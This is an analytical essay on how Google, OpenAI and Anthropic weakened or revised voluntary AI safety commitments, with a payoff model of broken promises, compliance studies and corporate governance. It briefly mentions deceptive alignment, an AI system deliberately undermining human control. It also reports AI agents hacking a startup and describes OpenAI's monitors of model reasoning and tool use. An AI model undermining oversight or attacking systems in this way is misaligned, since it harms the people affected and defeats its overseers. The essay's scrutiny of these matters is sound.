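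The growth of general-purpose AI is a fair reason to revise the text. A model that can write poems, code and military plans has no single principal purpose, so a ban written for purpose-built systems fits it badly. The common frameworks are a weaker reason, at least for dropping the exclusions. Google said it now uses a framework from NIST, the US standards agency, for its annual progress report, but that framework is a method for managing risk and does not list forbidden uses.

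The argument about democracies could justify selling AI to a democratic government's army, but it does not explain why Google should give up its ban on surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. A company could sell AI to those armies and still keep that ban.

Hassabis and Manyika announced in a post that Google was updating its principles, but they did not mention the exclusions. When AFP asked about the exclusions, a spokesperson referred it to the same post. AFP also noted that the announcement came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration and Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI safety. This timing is consistent with a political motive but is not enough to establish one.

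Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company would now "probably" work on technology that can kill people directly. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, asked Google to honour its earlier commitments.

In the same post, Google tightened its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, even as it became more permissive about weapons and surveillance. It added recommendations on where to concentrate security against model theft, and a procedure for preventing the misuse of dangerous capabilities. It also began to address "deceptive alignment", the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control.

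### Google's defence work since

In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that Biddle obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and war at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the leading developers and the Pentagon work together.

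In April 2026 Google went further and let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, relying on a report in The Information with an anonymous source, described the main terms:

- The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose".
- The system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.
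- The agreement gives Google no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions.
- Google will help to adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

The sentence about surveillance and autonomous weapons resembles the old exclusions, but Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said it carries no legal weight. It describes such uses as unwelcome, but the Pentagon would not breach the contract by pursuing them. A Google spokesperson called the deal an extension of a November agreement and said the company still opposed those uses.

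On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that on classified projects Google's representatives could not know how the military used the technology. This objection would have applied even if the 2018 exclusions had still been in force, because Google could not have enforced them on uses it couldn't see.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, for its classified networks (The Straits Times, *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies*, 2026). Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon, was not among them. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) counted eight by including Oracle. By then more than 1.3 million defence staff had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform. OpenAI's ChatGPT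 and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

It is hard to tell whether all this would have broken the 2018 principles, and Google no longer has to decide, because the exclusions are gone. Google could argue that injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general model. A critic could reply that the weapons exclusion also covered a technology's "implementation", and that a model that helps choose targets directly facilitates injury. The 2018 principles also required Google to consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom solution, and prototypes built for the Pentagon look more like custom work.

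### OpenAI's ban on military use

OpenAI loosened its rules on military work a year before Google did. Its ban on military use was in its usage policy, so the ban applied to customers. Until 10 January 2024, the policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version barred customers from using the service to "harm yourself or others". It kept weapons as an example but left out "military and warfare".

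OpenAI did not announce the removal. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported it two days later. Most people had missed it until then, according to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*. The Decoder published screenshots of the wording before and after the change.

OpenAI spokesman Niko Felix first said the company wanted a "clearer" and "more readable" policy, with universal principles that were easy to remember. He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In a later email, he said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the new policy would provide "the ability to have these discussions".

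Readability explains little of the change, because the phrase "military and warfare" was already clear. OpenAI's wish to do national security work is a better explanation, and Felix deserves some credit for giving it. However, allowing cybersecurity tools would have required only a narrow exception, and OpenAI deleted the whole ban.

An army that used ChatGPT to process supply orders would have violated the old policy, but under the new one it could argue that it was neither developing nor using a weapon. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the change could let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development, narrowly defined. She considered that distinction disingenuous because weapons depend on the command and control systems around them. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems,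 thought the new text put legal compliance ahead of safety, since much of warfare is lawful.

The old ban may have been weaker in practice than on paper. In 2023, The Intercept asked OpenAI whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and the company would not say. Eighteen months after deleting the ban, OpenAI signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

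### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

OpenAI began as a charity, and American charities describe their mission or main activities in a yearly tax return. The description has some legal weight, because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose and deserves its exemption. The programmer Simon Willison collected the wording for every year from 2016 to 2024. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found these changes:

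| Tax year | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to help the world build "safe AI technology" |
| 2018 | Drops the wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will develop and "responsibly deploy" safe AI itself, instead of helping the world to build it |
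| 2022 | Adds "safely", so that OpenAI aims to build AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2023 | No change |
| 2024 | Cuts everything to one sentence: the mission is to ensure that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the last change while reviewing the 2024 return, which came out in November 2025. He pointed out that the change came as OpenAI was turning from a nonprofit into a business increasingly focused on profit. Fortune (2026) reported concerns that OpenAI would now give safety less weight because its board includes investors who receive a share of the profits.

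Fortune also reported that every earlier return had contained the word "safely". In Willison's record, the word appears only in the returns for 2022 and 2023. But every version before 2024 mentioned safe AI in some form, so Fortune was right that the new sentence removed all the safety language. The new sentence also dropped the reference to freedom from financial pressure, which had been there since 2016.

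OpenAI had already stated its mission in almost the same words in its 2018 charter, which also has a section on long-term safety. The shorter mission statement on the tax return is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI changed its aims. However, an official who compared OpenAI's conduct with the mission on the form would no longer find anything there about safety or profit.

### OpenAI's safety framework

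OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and described the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the level of risk in the world had really changed, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

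A reasonable argument for the clause is that withholding a model may protect nobody if a similar dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival's safeguards were comparable and whether the added risk was meaningful. Outsiders could easily check only whether OpenAI had made the public announcement. The clause also means that OpenAI's rules now depend partly on how its least careful competitor behaves.

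On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again. Much of the text dated from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to the break-in. Its own tests had indicated that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities.

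OpenAI had already tightened its practices. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described a monitoring system in which programs flag suspicious activity and pass it to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, actions and tool use. OpenAI designed the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern.

The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (*OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Business Today).

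These measures made OpenAI's practice stricter, but whether the rewritten framework is stricter depends on its thresholds. Thresholds from 2023 may well be out of date, but a company that rewrites them just as its models arrive could move a limit it is about to hit. One test would be to compare the safeguards that the old and new versions require for a model with Astra's capabilities.

The framework also needs people to apply it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

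### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the most demanding promise of the three companies. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework published in September 2023, it pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards did not keep up with their capabilities. Unlike Google's exclusions, this pledge could have stopped the company's main work.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company promised to publish safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models. It argued that a careful developer that stopped alone would let less careful ones set the pace.

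That argument is plausible, since one company's pause does not stop the others. Withdrawing a pledge that a company no longer means to keep is also more honest than leaving it in place. But the new version no longer requires a pause when rivals are close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so it could have written the condition into the original pledge.

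On 30 November 2026, nine months later, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of data. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Amodei disclosed the delay along with an essay proposing laws to slow the most advanced AI development.

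In the essay he still rejected a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Google had made a similar argument in 2025. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Under the 2023 pledge, a pause depended on the state of Anthropic's safeguards, whereas this assurance depends on what its leaders believe.

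The delay is stricter than anything version 3.0 required, and it probably puts Anthropic at some disadvantage in a close race. But it is a single decision and sets no rule for the model after next. Anthropic could also end the delay once the six weeks are over without breaking any promise.

Bullock, the lawyer who criticised Google's contract, said that he agreed with many of the proposals in Amodei's essay but that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He said the only federal bill its lobbyists had supported was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only if catastrophic harm was imminent. His evidence about Anthropic's lobbying is a reason to compare the company's essays with the bills it supports, but it does not show that the delay was insincere.

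### The changes side by side

The companies announced every change in the table below that made their rules stricter. Of the five changes that loosened the rules, OpenAI announced its clause about rivals and Anthropic published its new policy, but outsiders had to find the other three by comparing old and new wording. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because reporters have less reason to look for rules that a company has quietly tightened. Still, anyone who wants to hold a developer to its published rules should keep dated copies of them.

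| Date | Text | Before | After | Company's reason | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google's AI principles | No single public text | Four applications "we will not pursue" | Powerful technology raises questions about its use | Google announced it after the Maven protest |
| January 2024 | OpenAI's usage policy | Ban on "military and warfare" | Ban on harming "yourself or others", with weapons as an example | Clearer wording, and room for national security work | The Intercept reported it |
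| February 2025 | Google's AI principles | Four applications "we will not pursue" | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" | AI is now a general-purpose technology, and democracies should lead in it | Reporters noticed the missing passage |
| February 2025 | Google's Frontier Safety Framework | First version, from 2024 | Additions on security, misuse and deceptive alignment | New capabilities may bring new risks | Google announced it |
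| April 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No exception for rivals' conduct | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | A rival's release could change the level of risk | OpenAI announced it |
| November 2025 | OpenAI's mission in its 2024 tax return | AI that "safely benefits humanity" | AI that "benefits all of humanity" | None on the form | Ebrahim noticed it |
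| February 2026 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Pause if safeguards lag | No pause without a significant lead over competitors | Stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace | Anthropic published the new version |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thresholds largely from 2023 | Rewrite announced, with stricter monitoring already in place | Models are reaching the thresholds | OpenAI announced it |
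| November 2026 | None (a decision about Anthropic's next model) | Pretraining on the original schedule | Delay of at least six weeks | Better security and alignment | Amodei announced it |

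## Why voluntary commitments weaken, and how far they are kept

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all dropped limits they had set for themselves. They may have been sincere when they set them, since a company can intend to keep a promise and still prefer to abandon it once keeping it requires a large sacrifice.

### Cheap to make, costly to keep

This is the same time inconsistency that tempts inspectors to relax once firms behave. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that always picks the best action for the moment can end up worse off than one that commits to a rule in advance. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never pay for flood defences there, but people expect it to protect the houses once they are built, so they build anyway.

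A developer's promise to pause has the same weakness, except that many people may believe it. Suppose a company promises to stop training if its safeguards are not ready when its models become dangerous. To use invented figures, the promise immediately brings in $30 million by attracting researchers and customers. The company sees a 20% chance that it will have to pause. A pause would cost it $100 million in lost business and save it $40 million by preventing accidents.

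Even if the company keeps its word, the promise is worth 30 + 0.2 × (40 − 100) = 18, so a sincere company has good reason to make it. Two years later, the safeguards are late. The company already has the 30, and pausing would leave it 60 worse off, while breaking the promise would leave it only 25 worse off because of bad publicity. It therefore carries on, although none of the figures has changed.

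A company that plans to break the promise would make it too, because doing so is still worth 30 − 0.2 × 25 = 25. Outsiders cannot tell the two companies apart by their promises. If outsiders foresaw the outcome, they would give neither company any credit, and both would lose the 30. With a penalty of more than 60 for breaking the promise, the company would pause when it had to, people could believe it, and it would still be 18 better off than with no promise. A company that means its promise therefore has a reason to want someone to enforce it.

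Sometimes the figures do change. If the company has grown and a pause now costs 200, the penalty would have to exceed 160 to hold it to its promise. But in this case the company has new information. If it had known the true cost at the start, the promise would have been worth −2 and it would not have made it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Much of the cost of a pause comes from competitors who carry on. If every developer paused together, the cost in the example might fall from 100 to 20, less than the 40 that a pause saves. Each company would then prefer a joint pause to no pause, which is why some make conditional commitments that apply only if rivals do the same.

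Anthropic's safety framework shows how such a condition can broaden. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, traces the condition through successive versions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second extended the exception to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

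Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors had weaker ones. Under version 3.0 of its scaling policy, from February 2026, it starts from a lower level and will go further if others do or if it has a clear lead. In the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the conditional commitments apply where Anthropic "can be confident" that other relevant developers are doing the same, so doubt about what they are doing now makes the weaker safeguards more likely to apply.

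Several companies can make sincere conditional promises that never take effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from an American nonprofit, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all endorsed the option of a pause in 2026. All three wanted companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify. None offered to stop first, and none defined what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

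Conditions can also make safeguards stronger. Anthropic has committed to making a significant effort to match any competitor that it knows has more effective safeguards, provided the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would copy this commitment.

### Companies as judges of their own rules

A company that writes its own rules also decides what they mean and when to change them. Anthropic published four versions of its framework between September 2023 and May 2025, then five more between February and July 2026. It has good reason to update a policy on a technology that changes quickly, but anyone who wants to judge its conduct must first work out which version applied at the time.

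Some of the revisions changed the thresholds themselves. Anthropic once had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 dropped this threshold and kept a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. By July, a model could also meet the higher threshold by being able to replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost.

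Companies also interpret their rules after the fact. According to the Future of Life Institute, journalists asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. He may have been right about what the rule allowed, but he was applying it to events he knew little about.

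A company that judges itself also has a reason not to look too closely. Anthropic argued that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The criticism is fair, but the same incentive will exist under any costly rule that the company applies to itself.

### Government customers and investors

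Powerful customers can press a company to drop its limits. In early 2026 Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. The Pentagon also classified the company as a "supply chain risk", which some commentators saw as political retaliation, according to Just Security.

Anthropic kept those limits on military use under heavy pressure, yet it dropped its pledge to pause in the same period. One possible explanation is that it had more to lose by pausing. Keeping the limits lost it one customer, though a very large one, while a pause could have pushed it out of the group of leading developers.

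The influence of investors is harder to document. They expect growth, and a pause delays it, so managers probably take their wishes into account. But this is an inference, as the reasons that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave for their changes were about technology, national security and rivals. Some investors may even prefer firm rules. Just Security cited a study of 52 listed American companies in which those with formal accountability structures for societal risk had less volatile share prices, though stable companies may be more likely to set up such structures.

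### What the compliance studies found

The most detailed study of compliance covers eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple a year later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as in the original text. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

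Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues reported the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits their other results. No company met all three indicators, so even if the other five companies had met two each, the average would have been only 20.8%.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could score zero on a promise it had kept. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies reported what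 their models can do, which they would probably have advertised anyway. The average score therefore doesn't measure what share of their promises the companies kept, or how much the promises changed their behaviour.

The commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit are easier to check, because they required a document. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. This test is strict, since a company fails if it misses one element. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which companies have published a framework. By March 2025 it included 11 companies, although xAI's framework was only a draft. Neither tracker measured whether companies followed their frameworks. Mistral still had no framework in June 2026,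 according to the Future of Life Institute.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies publish of what outsiders would need to test their promises, though it does not test the promises itself. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40, near its 2023 level of 37 (Exame, *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026). IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributed such differences mainly to how far each company chose to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives.

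The drop in the average score may exaggerate the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several of them harder to meet and scored some companies for the first time. Leaving out two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, would raise the average only to about 45. The harder indicators could explain more of the drop than those two companies do.

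Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote the index, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team stated that it had finalised all scores before then and that co-author Rishi Bommasani had reviewed Klyman's work. Klyman and Bommasani also co-wrote the White House study and modelled its method on the index. The two projects are therefore not independent evidence, and any flaw in the method could affect both.

The most recent evidence is the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

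The institute acknowledged that it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Reviewers also decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute has strong views, too. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The indicators include whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's survey, neither of which is evidence that the company keeps its promises.

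| Company | White House commitments (evidence to end of 2024) | Safety framework by March 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | 1.32 |
| xAI | Did not sign | Draft | 0.65 |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | 0.33 |

The companies rank in a similar order in each column, which suggests that they really do differ. But all three measures depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that publishes a lot will tend to do well on each. The top four companies in the table are also the four that loosened their pledges to pause. They published frameworks and described their models' abilities, which required them to give up fairly little, and retreated from the promise that could have stopped their main work. This is what the payoff example predicts,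 although four companies are a small sample.

### The case for revising a promise

Companies wrote their first safety frameworks with little experience. When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy, it said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years. Some of the old text was hardly usable because, for instance, it referred to a higher tier of safeguards that Anthropic had never clearly defined. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that some higher levels of security are not currently possible.

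Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge, pause and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and invoke the exception for rivals, which would tempt it to argue that its model added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge openly, explain why and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option as the most honest. They had at first reacted negatively to the change, but they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

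The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust. He noted that Karnofsky, who was now calling the earlier strategy an error, had not been at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But he accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on his post cited an earlier description of such commitments, which included delaying development "if needed". The commenter conceded that the description did not explicitly promise a pause even if rivals continued, but found it odd to read in an unstated exception for that case.

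Williams and Freund blamed Anthropic for not correcting that impression. Some people may have joined or trusted the company because of the pledge, and Anthropic keeps those benefits. The pledge also had some value even if a pause was unlikely, because breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny. A report that calls the risks unacceptable but still defends a release will probably draw less. Other companies may now weaken their own rules without becoming more transparent in return.

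The defence is stronger for some of Anthropic's changes than for others. The company learned how hard certain security measures are by building them, but it knew about competition from the start. If no company can safely act alone, Anthropic also has a strong reason to campaign for laws that bind every company. Williams and Freund thought it had done less of this than its own argument called for.

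### Telling learning from retreat

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can check how it changes its rules. A revision is more likely to reflect learning if:

- the company announces it before it takes effect, while critics can still influence it
- the company publishes its reasons, including what it knows now that it did not know when it made the promise
- someone other than management has to approve it
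- the old limit was not about to bind.

Anthropic explained its February change at length but released the new policy only on the day it took effect. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while others went ahead without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". This counts in its favour, though a company that expects to reach a limit can also drop it early. OpenAI gave some advance notice in August by announcing that it was rewriting its framework, but its next model was already close to a threshold. Google removed its exclusions on weapons and surveillance in 2025 without mentioning them.

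Published reasons are the weakest of these signs, because any company can write some. Approval is stronger evidence if whoever approves the change can refuse it without losing anything. Anthropic has adopted a version of this. When a decision to proceed with a model rests partly on how little risk the model adds to what already exists, the company's board and a separate trust must approve the risk report.

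Looking at several revisions together also helps. A company that is learning should sometimes find that its rules were too loose, so a series of changes that all relax them is a bad sign.

### Making promises harder to drop

In the payoff example, the company keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 60. A contract can increase that penalty by giving another party the right to sue. But the contract has to create a real duty, and a loosely worded clause may require little, as Google's classified deal with the Pentagon shows.

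Developers could also hold one another to their commitments. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in September that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Shared testing would help with conditional commitments, since each company could see more of what its rivals were doing. But as with other outside testers, Rubio-Licht argued, little would change unless a company had to fix or withhold a model that failed.

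Securities law penalises companies that mislead investors, so it could help against a company that secretly ignores a promise it still advertises. It does less about time inconsistency, because a company that made a promise sincerely and later withdraws it openly has not obviously misled anyone.

Consumer-protection law has a similar gap. A court found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act because its safety practices for children were insufficient, as Just Security noted. That case involved a product people were already using, whereas a pledge to pause training has little to do with anything a customer buys.

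A statute can also require a developer to follow its own published framework, as California's SB 53 does. The company still writes the text, though, and may write a less demanding one if it knows every line will be legally binding. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its statutory obligations and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so it may be able to loosen the policy without changing the document it relies on to comply with the law.

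When a promise isn't legally binding, the penalty for breaking it is damage to the company's reputation. Anthropic lost some people's trust when it dropped its pledge, but five months later it still ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's index, with the same C+ as before. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for backing away from its commitment, but its closest rivals had done the same.

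## Boards, trusts and employees as overseers inside the company

Outsiders can damage a company's reputation after it breaks a promise, but directors and employees may be able to prevent the breach. Directors can dismiss the chief executive, and employees often know about a problem before anyone else. But both depend on the company they are supposed to check. OpenAI and Anthropic have built unusual structures to make their directors more independent of investors.

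### What a board can see and order

A board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves major deals and can order managers to stop a project. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, also gives each director a right to inspect the company's books and records for purposes related to their role as a director.

In practice, directors mostly see what managers show them. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If a board had relied on briefings from the leaders who missed the May warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, it would probably have known even less than they did.

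Directors also have legal duties, which depend on the type of company. In an ordinary Delaware company, they must ultimately serve the shareholders. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that the board of such a company can pursue shareholders' financial interests together with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

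On balance, the public benefit corporation form gives directors more freedom. They can defend delaying a model for safety reasons even if the delay costs shareholders money. People harmed by a model released too early cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, because the Delaware statute lets only shareholders bring that claim. Those shareholders must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Courts will also accept any decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgement would approve it.

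Listing on a stock exchange makes it much easier for investors to qualify to sue, because they then need only $2 million of shares rather than 2% of the company. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that Anthropic was expected to be valued at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, 2% would be worth $30 billion, whereas many investment funds can afford $2 million of shares. But those investors might just as easily sue because the company gave safety too much weight as because it gave safety too little.

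A charity has no shareholders, so state attorneys general make sure its directors keep to its purpose. This gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California, both elected officials, a large say over OpenAI's future.

### OpenAI's board and the removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation and later opened a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board controlled. Microsoft put billions of dollars into the subsidiary but had no direct say in its governance, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The nonprofit's directors could in principle put the mission ahead of investors' financial interests.

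On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, but gave the public almost no details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and within five days Altman was back. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, reportedly played a key role in the removal and then supported Altman's return.

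The board had the legal power it needed but still lost, because the staff and Microsoft could have left it with a company that had no employees. Many employees also owned shares that would have lost value. The board did not explain its decision, which made it hard for anyone to take its side. A law firm later reviewed the episode and concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat.

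Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 for breach of contract, alleging that it had strayed too far from its nonprofit roots. OpenAI replied that Musk had known of its for-profit plans and supported them, and that he was a direct competitor through his own company, xAI. A rival may have a sound legal argument, but he also gains if the defendant loses, so private lawsuits are an uncertain substitute for an official whose job is to protect the charity.

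### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. A group of former employees and independent experts urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and in October both attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead.

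The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation and the power to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft received about 27%. The attorneys general attached conditions, including these:

- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release.
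- The committee's chair may attend the corporation's board meetings but is not one of its directors.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The condition about the mission is stricter than the law on public benefit corporations, which would let directors trade some safety for profit, and a public authority can enforce it. But when the restructuring took effect, every director of the Foundation except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the corporation's board. The Foundation's power to remove the corporation's directors is a weak check while nearly all the same people sit on both boards.

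The committee has become more independent over time. OpenAI set it up in May 2024, weeks after dismantling a team that worked on AI safety. Altman led it, and its task was to make recommendations (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent board committee with authority to delay launches (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*), and Altman left it.

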